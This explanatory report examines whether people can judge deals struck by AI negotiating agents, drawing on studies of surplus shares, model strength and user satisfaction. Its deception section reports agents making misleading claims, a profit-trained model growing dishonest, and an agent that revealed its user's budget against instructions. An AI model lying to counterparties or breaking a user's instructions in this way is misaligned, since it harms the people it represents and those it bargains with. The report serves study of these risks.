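# How well people understand and judge deals struck by AI negotiating agents

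## What does a person need to know to judge a deal made by an AI agent?

An AI negotiating agent is a program that bargains on behalf of a person or a company. Current agents run on large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so they negotiate in ordinary written language and can make, reject or accept offers without a human typing anything. The person an agent represents is its user (economists write "principal"). When both the buyer and the seller use agents, the two programs settle the terms that apply to their users.

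Some businesses already use AI agents routinely to negotiate deals. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Walmart began using an automated platform from the company Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its human negotiators could never have handled individually. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic essay on AI agents in markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect consumers to delegate to AI agents for the same reasons they hire human ones: the agent's time is cheaper than their own, the agent is better at the task, or they would rather not reveal who they are. The researchers also expect users to want agents that are capable, know their preferences and act on them faithfully. A user who sees only the finished deal has little evidence of whether an agent meets these standards.

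### From instructions to a closed deal

The user first gives the agent a brief, which can be very short. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulated consumer purchases without real shoppers, the buyer agent receives a product description, a maximum budget, and instructions to get the lowest price it can and refuse anything above the budget. The brief in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also includes a persona and a price at which the agent can always trade with the market if bargaining fails. In some trials the agent is given the opponent's exact limit, and in others only a range in which every value is equally likely to be the limit. Real users need a way to produce such a brief. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where agents traded the belongings of the company's employees, an AI interviewer asked each person about items, prices and bargaining style, and the answers became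 the agent's instructions.

According to Shahidi and colleagues, a brief can fail because people cannot fully or consistently state what they want, or because the agent misreads what they do state. Better models should reduce misreading but may not make people any better at stating what they want. An agent can therefore negotiate well and still reach a disappointing deal because the brief was poor.

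AI agents bargain by exchanging short messages. In one game reproduced in *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback* (Fu, Khot and colleagues, 2023), a seller model asks $20 for a balloon, the buyer model offers $10 and then $15, the seller names $18 as its lowest price, the buyer names $16 as its highest, and they close at $16. The seller's "lowest price" may have been a bluff, since it accepted less. Other set-ups are more structured. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), each agent filled in labelled fields for its goal, reasoning, message and proposed trade, and the software removed the reasoning before passing the rest to the opponent. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), agents wrote a private note before every public message and signalled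 agreement with a fixed phrase. Sometimes both agents used the phrase while their notes recorded different terms, so there was no valid deal.

Systems involve the user at different points in a negotiation. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the fullest involvement. The user and agent first consult in private. Then, at each turn, the agent sends a proposal, asks its user a question, or accepts the standing offer. If the agent accepts, the user is asked to consent. If the user refuses, bargaining continues, and if the turns run out, both sides get nothing. The user never sees the messages between the two agents, so when deciding whether to consent, the user knows the negotiation only through the agent's account of it. When no user is present, the agent works from a written description of the user's preferences, and its acceptance closes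 the deal.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment with human players, varies how much the player is involved. An Advisor recommends a move and gives a reason, a Coach comments on a move the player has drafted, and a Delegate acts by itself. The player can read the Delegate's reasoning but cannot veto its decision. Users were even less involved in Project Deal, where agents did not consult them or seek their approval once trading began.

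### Reservation price, surplus and share

Defining "a good deal" requires a few terms from the study of bargaining. *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT course handout by Rowe, defines a reservation point as the point at which a party's best alternative becomes preferable to continuing. In a sale, this is the *reservation price*, the least a seller will take or the most a buyer will pay. The *bargaining range* is the distance between the two sides' reservation prices. If the seller's minimum exceeds the buyer's maximum, the range is negative, and they cannot settle unless at least one of them changes their limit. The *surplus* is the gain from a deal compared with no deal, and each side's part of it is its *share*.

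Suppose someone is selling a lamp and would take $40, while the buyer would pay $80. The agents settle at $50.

- Surplus: $80 − $40 = $40
- Seller's gain: $50 − $40 = $10, a share of 25%
- Buyer's gain: $80 − $50 = $30, a share of 75%

The seller had asked for at least $40, sees a price of $50 and is content. A stronger agent might have reached $65, which would have given the seller a gain of $25 and a share of 62.5%.

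If the buyer's limit were instead $52, the seller would still get $50 and read the same message from the agent, but the surplus would be only $12, and the seller would have taken $10 of it, or 83%. No agent could have gotten $65 from this buyer. The seller can't tell the two cases apart without information from outside the deal, such as the buyer's true limit, the going price of similar lamps, or the price a different agent got from the same buyer.

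Lopsided splits of this kind occur between models. In a game by Bianchi and colleagues, the seller's cost was 40 and the buyer's limit was 60, and each side knew only its own figure. As the buyer, GPT-4 brought the average price down to about 41, which left the seller roughly 1 of the 20 units of surplus. A person represented by the seller's agent would have seen a sale above cost.

So far the parties have had a fixed gain to divide, which negotiation researchers call a *distributive* problem. In an *integrative* problem, they can increase the total gain if each gives way on what matters less to them in return for what matters more. Davidson and colleagues give the example of sharing a pizza. Alice is hungrier than Bob, Bob cares more about having a thick crust, and both do better if Bob gives up some slices in return for the crust he wants. In the lamp sale, suppose the buyer has no car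 and would pay $12 more for delivery, which would cost the seller $4 in time and petrol. If they agree on $58 including delivery, the seller gains $14 and the buyer gains $34. Each is $4 better off than before, and the total gain has grown from $40 to $48.

A list of agreed terms doesn't show trades that neither agent proposed, which makes the deal harder for the user to judge. Agents can easily miss such trades. The models that Davidson and colleagues tested, for example, had the most trouble with games that had room for cooperation.

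### How people judge without a comparison

People also struggle to judge deals they negotiate themselves. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, observe that outside a classroom exercise, negotiators may know exactly what their deal is worth but rarely know the best deal the other side would have accepted. They rely on intuition instead. Larrick and Wu (2007), in *Claiming a large slice of a small pie*, found across three studies that negotiators systematically underestimate the bargaining range and so overestimate their share of it.

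*A Worse Deal than You Think?*, a summary of this work by Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, describes Jill, who would sell her car for as little as $2,300 and gets $2,450. She guesses that the buyer would have paid at most $2,500, so she thinks she got 75% of a $200 range. But the buyer presumably didn't know she would accept $2,300, or he would have held out for a lower price. By the same logic, she has probably misjudged his limit.

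Larrick and Wu's explanation is that bargaining corrects people who overestimate how far the other side will go, but not people who underestimate it. A lamp seller who thinks the buyer's limit is $55 asks for $55, gets it, and has no reason to revise the guess. A seller who thinks the limit is $100 asks for $95, is refused, and lowers the guess. So even if first guesses are right on average, the guesses that remain after bargaining are too low. Jill at least heard the buyer haggle, which a user who delegates may not. But Larrick and Wu studied people who did their own bargaining, so the size of the error could differ under delegation.

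Without a comparison, a person's satisfaction is a poor guide to how good a deal is. In *What makes negotiators happy?* (Novemsky and Schweitzer, 2004), business students bargained in pairs over a used truck. The agreed price accounted for under 1% of the variation in buyers' satisfaction and about 6% in sellers'. Their beliefs about how well they had done compared with others in the same role accounted for 23% in buyers and 17% in sellers, although nobody had told them how the others did.

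In another of their studies, 265 people at a train station all imagined paying $80 for an old coin when they would have paid up to $110. Those given no further information rated their satisfaction at an average of 5.68 on a nine-point scale. Those who read that the seller would have accepted $30 averaged 3.10. Even those who read that the seller's minimum was $70, and who had therefore gained three-quarters of the surplus, averaged only 4.73, though that smaller drop could be due to chance.

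People's satisfaction with a deal also depends on which price they compare it to. *Disconnecting Negotiated Outcomes and Evaluations* (Galinsky, Medvec and Mussweiler, 2002) found that negotiators who focused on their target price got better deals than those who focused on their limit, the worst price they would accept, but were less satisfied with them. Reminding them of their limit afterwards raised their satisfaction. An agent that reports the agreed price next to the user's limit would probably have a similar effect, since almost any deal looks good compared with the limit.

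### Comprehension, evaluation and detection

"Do people understand the deals their agents make?" bundles together three abilities, and a person can have one without the others.

*Comprehension* is knowing the terms the agents agreed on, including the item, the price, and who delivers it and when. Researchers can test it with a quiz scored against the record of the deal. They also use "comprehension check" for a test of whether participants understand how the study works. Players in *Choose Your Agent* had to pass checks on the game's rules and the AI modes before they started, but passing them does not show that a player could state the terms of a trade the Delegate had made.

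*Evaluation* means telling whether the terms are good compared with what was available. To test this, researchers need to know the right answer. They can assign both sides' reservation prices, calculate the share that each of several deals gives the user, and ask the user to rank the deals. With real belongings, nobody knows the true limits, so researchers have to judge the rankings using stated prices or what the same item sold for in another negotiation.

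*Detection* is noticing that one's agent was outmatched, misled or disloyal. Researchers can test whether users notice a mismatch by asking, "Was the other side's agent better than yours?" They must also ask some users whose agents were evenly matched, because some people will say yes regardless. To test whether users notice that they or their agent was misled, researchers also need the transcripts to know what really happened.

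The lamp seller could answer every quiz question correctly and still think $50 was a fine price. If the seller saw that five similar lamps had sold for $65 each, they would recognize that $50 was low, but they might blame a slow week or a scuffed shade without suspecting the agent. A user can also know that their agent was the weaker one and not know whether this cost them $1 or $15.

### What the usual measures can reveal

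Few studies run these tests. Most use questions from a standard set. Project Deal, for example, asked people to rate their satisfaction, rate fairness on a seven-point scale whose opposite ends meant that a deal was unfair to one side or the other, rank the bundles of trades each person had ended up with, and report their willingness to pay for such a service. Willingness to pay is the least direct measure of the deal's quality. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people may sensibly hand over decisions to an agent that decides no better than they do, or somewhat worse, because it saves them so much effort.

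The most developed instrument is the Subjective Value Inventory, which Curhan and colleagues published in 2006. They asked 103 students, members of the public and negotiation practitioners what they valued in negotiations, coded the answers into 20 categories and had negotiation theorists sort these into groups. The result was a questionnaire of 16 items, four for each part:

- feelings about the instrumental outcome (did I get good terms?)
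- feelings about the self (did I save face and do the right thing?)
- feelings about the negotiation process (did the other side listen, was it fair?)
- feelings about the relationship (is there trust for the future?)

Curhan and colleagues tested the questionnaire on 104 master's students, who negotiated a deal that the researchers could score in points. Feelings about the outcome correlated with points at r = 0.25, so the two shared about 6% of their variation. The other three parts of the questionnaire did not correlate with points at all. The questionnaire is therefore a weak guide to how good the deal was, but it does measure something that matters. Weeks later, students with high scores were more willing to have the same counterpart as a teammate, with part of a course grade at stake. Points did not predict this willingness.

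Delegation adds a further complication, because two of the four parts concern an encounter with the other side that the agent's user may never have had. It also matters who fills in the inventory. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, "subjective value" meant the impression an agent left on its counterpart, not on the person it represented. The counterpart was usually another agent, though in a separate part of the study it was a human. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) used the same four parts to assess how well an AI mediator prepared students for a dispute between roommates, but those students were preparing to speak for themselves.

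| Measure | Comprehension | Evaluation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rating | No | Only if ratings rise and fall with a known share | No; a low rating has many possible causes |
| Fairness rating | No | Weakly; a lopsided split can seem fair to someone who does not know the other side's limit | No |
| Ranking of several deals | No; a user can rank on a vague impression | Yes, if researchers know what each deal was worth to that user | No; a user can put a weak agent's deal last without knowing why |
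| Willingness to pay | No | No; the answer mixes deal quality with saved effort | No |
| Subjective Value Inventory | No | Weakly, and only through its first part | At most a hint, through distrust of the other side |

### From models playing each other to agents with users

The early experiments had no users, so researchers could not measure how well users judged the deals. In May 2023, Fu and colleagues tested whether models could get better at bargaining over a balloon with advice from a third model, and they measured improvement only by the balloon's price. Davidson and colleagues (January 2024) and Bianchi and colleagues (February 2024) used bargaining as a general test of model ability, with payoff tables and private valuations that the researchers made up.

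Studies of AI negotiation began to include human participants in 2025, at first as coaches. Vaccaro and colleagues recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, the rental of a flat and a job offer. The participants wanted their agents to win, but they did not own the chair or need the flat.

In work published in 2026, some users had a personal stake in the outcome. The agents in Project Deal sold things their users owned, and the players in *Choose Your Agent* decided each turn whether to use the AI's help in their own games. In October 2026, Pan and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to play a user who was involved from the first instruction to the final consent, across seven games and eight agent models. Their 11,200 runs therefore contain no human judgement of a deal.

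## How much does a stronger agent gain over a weaker one?

Whether people notice that their agent was outmatched depends partly on how much they lost as a result. Researchers have measured that loss mainly by having models bargain with each other under assigned limits. In one study, students bargained against an agent, but the other experiments involved no people, and none asked anyone to judge a deal. In the most recent tests, swapping one agent for another changed its side's share of the surplus by about 3 to nearly 30 percentage points. For someone selling a lamp with $40 of surplus at stake, that is between $1 and $11.

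### Weak buyers and weak sellers in 2025

*The Automated but Risky Game* had buyer and seller agents negotiate over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale price, which GPT-4o had estimated. Nine models played both roles against each other, with buyer budgets that ranged from 20% below wholesale to 20% above retail. The main score was the *price reduction rate*, the buyer's discount as a percentage of the retail price. If an item lists at $100 and sells for $94, the rate is 6%.

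To measure how much a weaker agent loses, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent. When it bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. With the much older GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the discount fell to 3.0% and the average payment rose by 2.1%. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the discount grew to 17.4% and the average payment fell by 14.1%. Two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family lost less, 1–2% as buyers and 7–8% as sellers.

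Both headline figures understate the loss. The 2% is a percentage of the whole price, but the buyer could bargain over only part of that price, and GPT-3.5 got half the discount that a stronger agent got. The 14% is the fall in the average sale price, although it is described as lost profit. A shop that pays $80 for an item and sells it for $86 instead of $100 loses 14% of its revenue and 70% of its profit.

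The figures are also rough. They come from 39 cases that every pairing of models completed, and the average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive houses largely determine the result.

Weak sellers probably lost more than weak buyers because they had more to lose. Even DeepSeek-R1 got only 6% off the retail price when it negotiated against itself, so a buyer who paid full price would have been about 6% worse off. But a seller can end up selling at cost or below.

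Some agents did worse than bargain badly. The researchers describe four failures:

- **Breaking the budget.** The smaller Qwen model exceeded its user's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. As sellers, the same two models also sold below cost in 7.9% and 5.8% of cases.
- **Overpaying.** Some buyers with large budgets paid more than the retail price. Typically the seller had asked what the budget was, the buyer had revealed it despite instructions to avoid doing so, and the seller had then raised its price to match.
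- **Deadlock.** Some buyers kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one, until the 30 rounds ran out.
- **Settling early.** Buyers with generous budgets tended to accept any price below the budget. Their average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller than that of buyers with tight budgets, though part of this gap is probably mechanical, since someone with a tight budget can only buy at a steep discount.

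A user could catch the first two by comparing the price with the budget and the retail price, and a deadlock is obvious because there is no deal. Early settlement is much harder to notice because the user gets the item within budget, often below the retail price, and can't see the discount the agent didn't pursue.

### Newer models make fewer blunders but still divide the surplus unevenly

All nine of those models are now obsolete, and the better models tested since rarely accept a deal that loses money. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. A buyer agent and a seller agent had to agree on the order quantity and the total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. Liang and Xu tested three tiers of models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the weakest tier agreed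 to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6%, and the top tier in none.

Nearly all of these bad contracts came from two older models that don't reason step by step before answering. Buyers made more of the mistakes than sellers, probably because a buyer has to estimate how much it will sell, while a seller only has to compare the payment with its costs. A company that knows its own numbers can catch such contracts with an automatic profit check, which Liang and Xu recommend for weaker models.

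Checking that a deal is profitable does not reveal whether an agent won a poor share of the surplus. The table below shows the share each of four agents won against GPT-5.2, the strongest OpenAI model in the study. The dollar figures apply those shares to the lamp sale, where the limits are $40 and $80.

| Agent | Share when selling to GPT-5.2 | Share when buying from GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62% (gets $65) | 38% (pays $65) |
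| Gemini 3 Pro | 57% (gets $63) | 54% (pays $58) |
| GPT-5-mini | 48% (gets $59) | 35% (pays $66) |
| Qwen3-Max | 34% (gets $53) | 59% (pays $56) |

The stronger of the two OpenAI models did better as both buyer and seller. As in the 2025 experiment, sellers lost much more than buyers by using the weaker model (14 percentage points versus 3). Anthropic's Project Deal also found that a stronger Claude model sold for more and paid less than a weaker one.

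Across companies, however, a model's general strength was a poor guide to how much it gained. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's strongest model in the study, was the best buyer in the table and the worst seller. It could find profitable contracts, since two copies of it achieved 98.7% of the possible surplus, but it gave most of that surplus away when selling. Liang and Xu conclude that a model's capability mainly determines how much value a deal creates, while its provider is a better guide to who gets that value. They don't know what in the companies' training causes these differences, which could change with a new release.

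Instructions mattered more than either. Each agent was told how patient both sides were, expressed as a number that multiplied a side's profit for every extra round. With a value of 0.9, for example, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first. The buyer got 40% of the surplus on average when it was the less patient side, and 71% when the seller was. A strong agent told to hurry may therefore do worse than a weaker one told it can wait.

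Individual deals also varied widely. Patience, model tier, the level of demand and who made the first offer together explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Some of the rest reflects differences between providers, but a user would still learn little from a single deal about how good the agent is.

### Closing a deal is a poor sign of a good one

When two models bargain, a good result can mean that one agent is strong or that the other is weak. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving every agent the same opponent. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, fixed rules set the opponent's prices, and a language model only puts those decisions into words. Each of the 13 models tested took part in 1,800 price negotiations. In a third of these, no acceptable deal was possible, so the agent should have walked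 away.

Almost every model nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but some got better deals than others. Among models that closed at least 97% of the possible deals, the average share of the surplus ranged from 52% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. On the lamp, that difference would be about $7. Doubao had the highest closing rate, at 99.9%. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model included for comparison, got only 19% of the surplus, partly because it failed to close about half of the possible deals. A simple program that gave up 30% of its remaining room with each offer got 39%.

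A user might not be able to tell which side had the better negotiator, even if they knew which models were involved. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than the newer Opus 4.7, and Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, did better than GPT-5.5. The ranking stayed much the same when the researchers replaced the invented prices with price histories from Amazon.

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, tests agents on scheduling a meeting and buying a product. It scores them on *outcome optimality*, the share of the available value that the agent gets for its user, from 0 to 1, and on *due diligence*, how often the agent's decisions match those of a simple program that acts as a competent representative would. The program gathers the relevant information first, opens with a position that favors the user, and concedes only when it has run out of better options.

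The second score is meant to separate skill from luck. An agent that accepts the first offer without checking anything might still get a good price if the seller happens to be generous. Microsoft calls this result "lucky" and calls a good price reached by a careful process "robust". It calls a poor result "negligent" if the agent was careless and "ineffective" if the agent was careful.

The agents completed nearly all of their tasks. In scheduling, more than half of the results were robust. In purchases, all four models paid close to their user's maximum price, which left almost the entire surplus to the seller. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of purchases. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were ineffective in about 90%, meaning they bargained but gained very little. Telling the agents to push for the best possible result helped GPT-5.4 the most, but its purchase score rose by only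 0.12.

These users would have received the product they wanted at a price within their limit. But the experiment doesn't show that they lost because the seller had a stronger agent. The seller was always Gemini 3 Flash, which did just as badly when it was also the buyer, though in Liang and Xu's study two copies of that model divided the surplus almost evenly. Microsoft's set-up may have favored the seller, which always made the first offer and asked for more than the buyer's limit. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark, makes the related criticism that Microsoft's results depend on which language model plays the other side.

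### Could a skilled user check the agent's work?

A user who is good at negotiating might hope to judge an agent's deal by comparing it with what they could have got themselves. The closest evidence on this comes from *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), in which business students negotiated with GPT-5 by text at the end of a negotiation course. In one exercise, the students were selling a property and negotiated only the price. Across 68 sessions, they got 39.7% of the surplus on average and GPT-5 got 60.3%.

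The students did better in a second exercise, a job offer with several terms to settle. They got 53.8% of the surplus across 40 sessions, though a lead that small could be due to chance. They had just been coached on this type of negotiation, and GPT-5 had extra software to help it track the discussion and plan.

If trained negotiators lose to an agent on price, their own ability is too low a standard for judging agents. An agent could get a better price than its user would have and still do much worse than a stronger agent. This probably applies even more to untrained people and to agents newer than GPT-5.

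People may also miss trades that would benefit both sides. When students negotiated a similar job offer with each other, they achieved 87% of the possible joint gain on average, while pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96%. Some models did worse than the students, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 80%.

But the students were bargaining, not judging deals an agent had made for them. Recognizing a poor deal might be easier than negotiating a good one, especially with the figures laid out and no opponent to answer, though *PieArena* didn't test this.

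### How a stronger agent gets a better price

The opening offer has a large effect on the final price. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated car sales with ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. The final deals followed the first price named much more closely than they followed what the two sides valued. An agent that opens ambitiously therefore starts with an advantage. Gemini 3 Pro, which did well against other companies' models in Liang and Xu's study, typically began by claiming 82–92% of the surplus.

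In some of the simulated sales of groceries and other cheap goods in *Used Car Salesbots?*, one agent knew the other side's exact limit while its opponent knew only a range. In all five of the standard models tested, the less-informed side got more of the surplus, the opposite of what economic theory predicts. For example, when both sides were Claude Sonnet 4.6, the buyer got 52% of the surplus when both agents knew both limits and 70% when only the seller did.

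Opening offers largely explain why agents that didn't know the other side's limit did better than agents that did. Suppose a rice seller will accept no less than $1.90, and the buyer's agent knows only that this limit is between $1.20 and $2.10, so it opens near $1.20. An agent that knew the true limit would usually open higher, because it would know the seller couldn't accept $1.20. About two-thirds of the time, the uninformed agents opened with an offer that the other side could not have accepted. The informed agents made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more.

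Agents also differ in how easily they concede. GPT-5.2 held out slightly longer when selling to GPT-5-mini than GPT-5-mini did when selling to GPT-5.2, and it earned an average of $931 per contract compared with GPT-5-mini's $680. Zhang and colleagues found that every model they tested got a smaller share when the opponent's tone gave real clues about its attitude. The clues should have helped, but a warm tone led the agents to concede too much.

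Many agents are good at working out what the other side wants but bad at using that knowledge. In one version of the car sale, Cosentino and colleagues told the seller's agent what mattered most to the buyer. The agent tended to give the buyer those things without asking for a higher price in return, as a good negotiator would have done. The buyer therefore did better, and the seller worse, than when neither had been told anything. Requiring agents to write down what they wanted in return for each concession did not make the final deals more efficient. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes similar habits in models generally, including revealing information too early and preferring a bad agreement to none.

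### Deception and ordinary hard bargaining

None of the tactics described so far requires the stronger agent to say anything false. Suppose the lamp buyer's agent offers $42 and raises its offer a dollar at a time until the seller's agent gives in at $50. The seller has been outbargained without being deceived. If the buyer's agent instead falsely says that the same lamp is on sale nearby for $45, and the seller's agent believes this and drops its price to $50, the seller gets the same amount because of a lie.

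Agents mislead each other. In one example from *Used Car Salesbots?*, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 asked for $1.95 and said this was a fair price, barely above cost. Another language model, which could see both sides' true limits, rated the agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). Agents that knew both limits scored between 1.0 and 1.3 on average, which corresponds to misleading but technically true statements. The agents that received these statements were slightly too trusting.

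The agents that made these misleading statements generally got the smaller share. But both sides used the same model, so these results don't show whether a strong agent could profit more from deceiving a weaker one.

*PieArena* did pair different models, and agents that lied more than their opponents got slightly more of the surplus. A difference in lying of one standard deviation was associated with about 2 extra percentage points. This is a correlation, and the gain is small compared with many of the gaps between models described above.

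Deception could matter more if companies train agents specifically to make money. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own profit and had it bargain with the untrained version. The trained agents got better prices and became less honest, although nothing in the training rewarded dishonesty. One trained seller pushed the average price above the most the buyer was supposed to pay, so buyers lost money on average.

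The researchers reran some of the negotiations without messages, using only offers, to see how much of this depended on what the agents said. The trained buyer lost almost all of its advantage, so that advantage had come mostly from its messages. The trained seller still got high prices when it made a sale, but it closed far fewer deals.

A user might catch a lie by checking the statements in the transcript, if they can find out the facts. That check won't reveal hard bargaining, such as a tough opening offer, because the offer contains no false statement.

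An agent can also repeat a lie it has been told. In a negotiation reproduced in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a seller run by Claude Sonnet 5 would have gained from a trade but falsely told the buyer's agent, run by GPT-5.1, that it wouldn't. GPT-5.1 then relied on this claim when explaining its own position. A user who got the same explanation from their agent would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

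## Did people notice when a weaker model bargained for them?

The most direct test so far is Project Deal, a market that Anthropic ran for its employees in December 2025 and described in April 2026. Each person had four agents that bought and sold for them under the same instructions. Two of the four ran on either a strong or a weak model, chosen at random. The weak model made fewer deals and got worse prices, but people rated its deals about as fair and satisfying as the strong model's. Somewhat more people ranked the strong model's results higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

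### Four markets with the same people and belongings

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered, and each got $100 to trade with. Afterwards, Anthropic gave each person a gift card for the $100 plus what their agent had earned, minus what it had spent. The agents traded the employees' own belongings, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

Each agent's instructions came from an interview that lasted less than ten minutes. One employee, Mark, wanted to come across to coworkers as nice, not as a haggler. Another, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck.

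The agents traded on Slack, a workplace chat program. Software picked agents at random, and each could then post an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents had no fixed format, so they had to find buyers, propose prices and answer counteroffers in ordinary sentences. They did this without consulting their users, which Anthropic does not recommend for agents in the real world.

Four of these markets ran at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The draw was separate in each, so a person could have Opus in one and Haiku in the other.

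One of the all-Opus markets was real, so people would hand over the goods and pay the agreed prices. The other three markets were simulations. Participants didn't know which market was real or how the markets differed. They could read the agents' conversations in two of the four, one all-Opus and one mixed, because those took place in Slack channels open to them.

After trading ended, Anthropic showed people what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and asked for their opinions. Of the 69 participants, 61 ranked the four sets of results and 52 finished the whole survey. They learned which market was real only after the survey, and then met to swap their belongings.

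Without this order, people who knew which market was real might have ignored the other three, and people who knew which agent was Opus might have rated its deals higher for that reason alone.

### The stronger model made more deals

In the real market, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Every agent there ran on Opus, so the evidence about how the models differed comes mainly from the two mixed markets.

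Comparing everyone who had Opus with everyone who had Haiku would be risky with so few people, because Opus might by chance have gone to more of the people with desirable things. Someone offering a snowboard and a ruby will probably do better than someone offering three old mugs, whichever model they have.

Anthropic therefore compared each person's results with Haiku to the same person's results with Opus. Suppose Dana offers the same eight items in both mixed markets. Her Haiku agent makes four deals in one, and her Opus agent makes six in the other. Her belongings, limits and instructions didn't change, so they can't explain the difference. Luck still could, because the agents took turns in random order and some of the other people's agents changed too. Averaging over many people who had a different model in each market makes luck a less likely explanation.

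People completed 2.07 more deals with Opus than with Haiku (p = 0.001). If the model had no effect, there would be about a one in a thousand chance of seeing a difference at least this large. Researchers usually call a result *statistically significant* if this probability, the p-value, is below 0.05.

Two deals was a large difference, because each person made only about five in each mixed market. That figure comes from dgallitelli, a blogger who analyzed the study's technical appendix and counted 364 deals across the two mixed markets. Luck also made a large difference. The blogger's counts imply that the second all-Opus market closed 232 deals, 46 more than the real one, with the same people, models and instructions. Anthropic ran two markets of each kind to reduce the risk of mistaking such swings for an effect of the model.

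The evidence is weaker for sales alone. An item was about 7 percentage points more likely to sell when Opus offered it, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Only about a third of the items in the mixed markets sold, so a true difference of 7 points would matter. But people listed about eight items each, so it would mean roughly half an extra sale per person. That would account for only part of the extra deals, and more of them probably came from buying.

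Extra purchases aren't necessarily a benefit. A person whose agent buys two more items ends up with a smaller gift card, so whether they are better off depends on how much they wanted the items.

### It also got better prices for the same things

Anthropic compared prices the same way, using items instead of people. It found 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, with an Opus agent selling in one and a Haiku agent in the other. Opus sold the same item for $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011). Because each item is compared with itself, the difference can't come from Opus having better things to sell.

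A broken folding bike had one of the widest price gaps between Opus and Haiku sellers. The buyer, Rowan, had a cowboy agent that had advertised for any kind of bike and said it could spend up to $100. In an all-Opus market, the seller's agent suggested about $75. Rowan's agent pointed out that the tires and latch needed work and offered $55, then accepted the seller's agent's counteroffer of $65. In another market, a Haiku agent sold Rowan the same bike for $38. The $27 gap is more than seven times the average, so most people with Haiku lost far less on a sale than the bike's owner did.

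A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when an Opus agent was selling it and $35 when a Haiku agent was. The Opus agent asked for $60, and several interested buyers bid the price up. The Haiku agent asked for $40 and then came down. The $20 difference in asking prices was two-thirds of the $30 difference in sale prices, which is consistent with the strong influence of opening offers in simulated negotiations.

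In the comparison of 44 items, the buyer's model could also have changed between the two sales. If Opus sold a lamp to Haiku for $25 and Haiku sold it to Opus for $20, the $5 difference could be due to the seller's model, the buyer's model or both. To separate the two effects, Anthropic fitted a regression, which estimates several influences at once, to all 782 deals in the four markets. This was possible because 161 items sold at least twice, some of them between different combinations of models. The all-Opus markets provided more prices for each item, and so a better estimate of its usual price.

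For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller (p = 0.030), and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer (p = 0.015). The last column of the table applies these estimates to each pairing, assuming the two effects add up. The other figures are the plain averages that dgallitelli lists for the mixed markets.

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Deals | Average price | Same item, compared with Opus selling to Opus |
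|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | 115 | $18.63 | (baseline) |
| Opus | Haiku | 93 | $24.18 | $2.45 more |
| Haiku | Opus | 104 | $18.84 | $2.68 less |
| Haiku | Haiku | 52 | $19.69 | $0.23 less |

The plain averages are misleading because each pairing traded different items. They make Haiku look slightly better than Opus at selling to an Opus buyer, and they exaggerate how much Haiku buyers overpaid. The 30% gap between the first two rows is $5.55, more than twice the estimate for the same item, yet dgallitelli takes it as a sign that Opus was exploiting the weaker model.

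According to these estimates, two weak agents settle on nearly the same price as two strong ones. A Haiku seller gives up a few dollars, and a Haiku buyer fails to take advantage of it. People with Haiku therefore lost money on price mainly when the other side had Opus.

A loss of about $2.50 is small, but so were most of the deals. The median price was $12, and the loss was 12–13% of the average price of $20.05. It would be a larger share of the surplus, which is the gap between the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay. Anthropic reported the model's effect in dollars and not as a share of the surplus, so this example is hypothetical. If the seller of a $12 item would have accepted $8 and the buyer would have paid $16, a loss of $2.68 would be a third of the $8 surplus.

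Someone who made five deals through Haiku, each about $2.50 worse than it could have been, would have lost about $13 in total. That loss would be hard to notice because it would be spread over several items, each at a plausible second-hand price.

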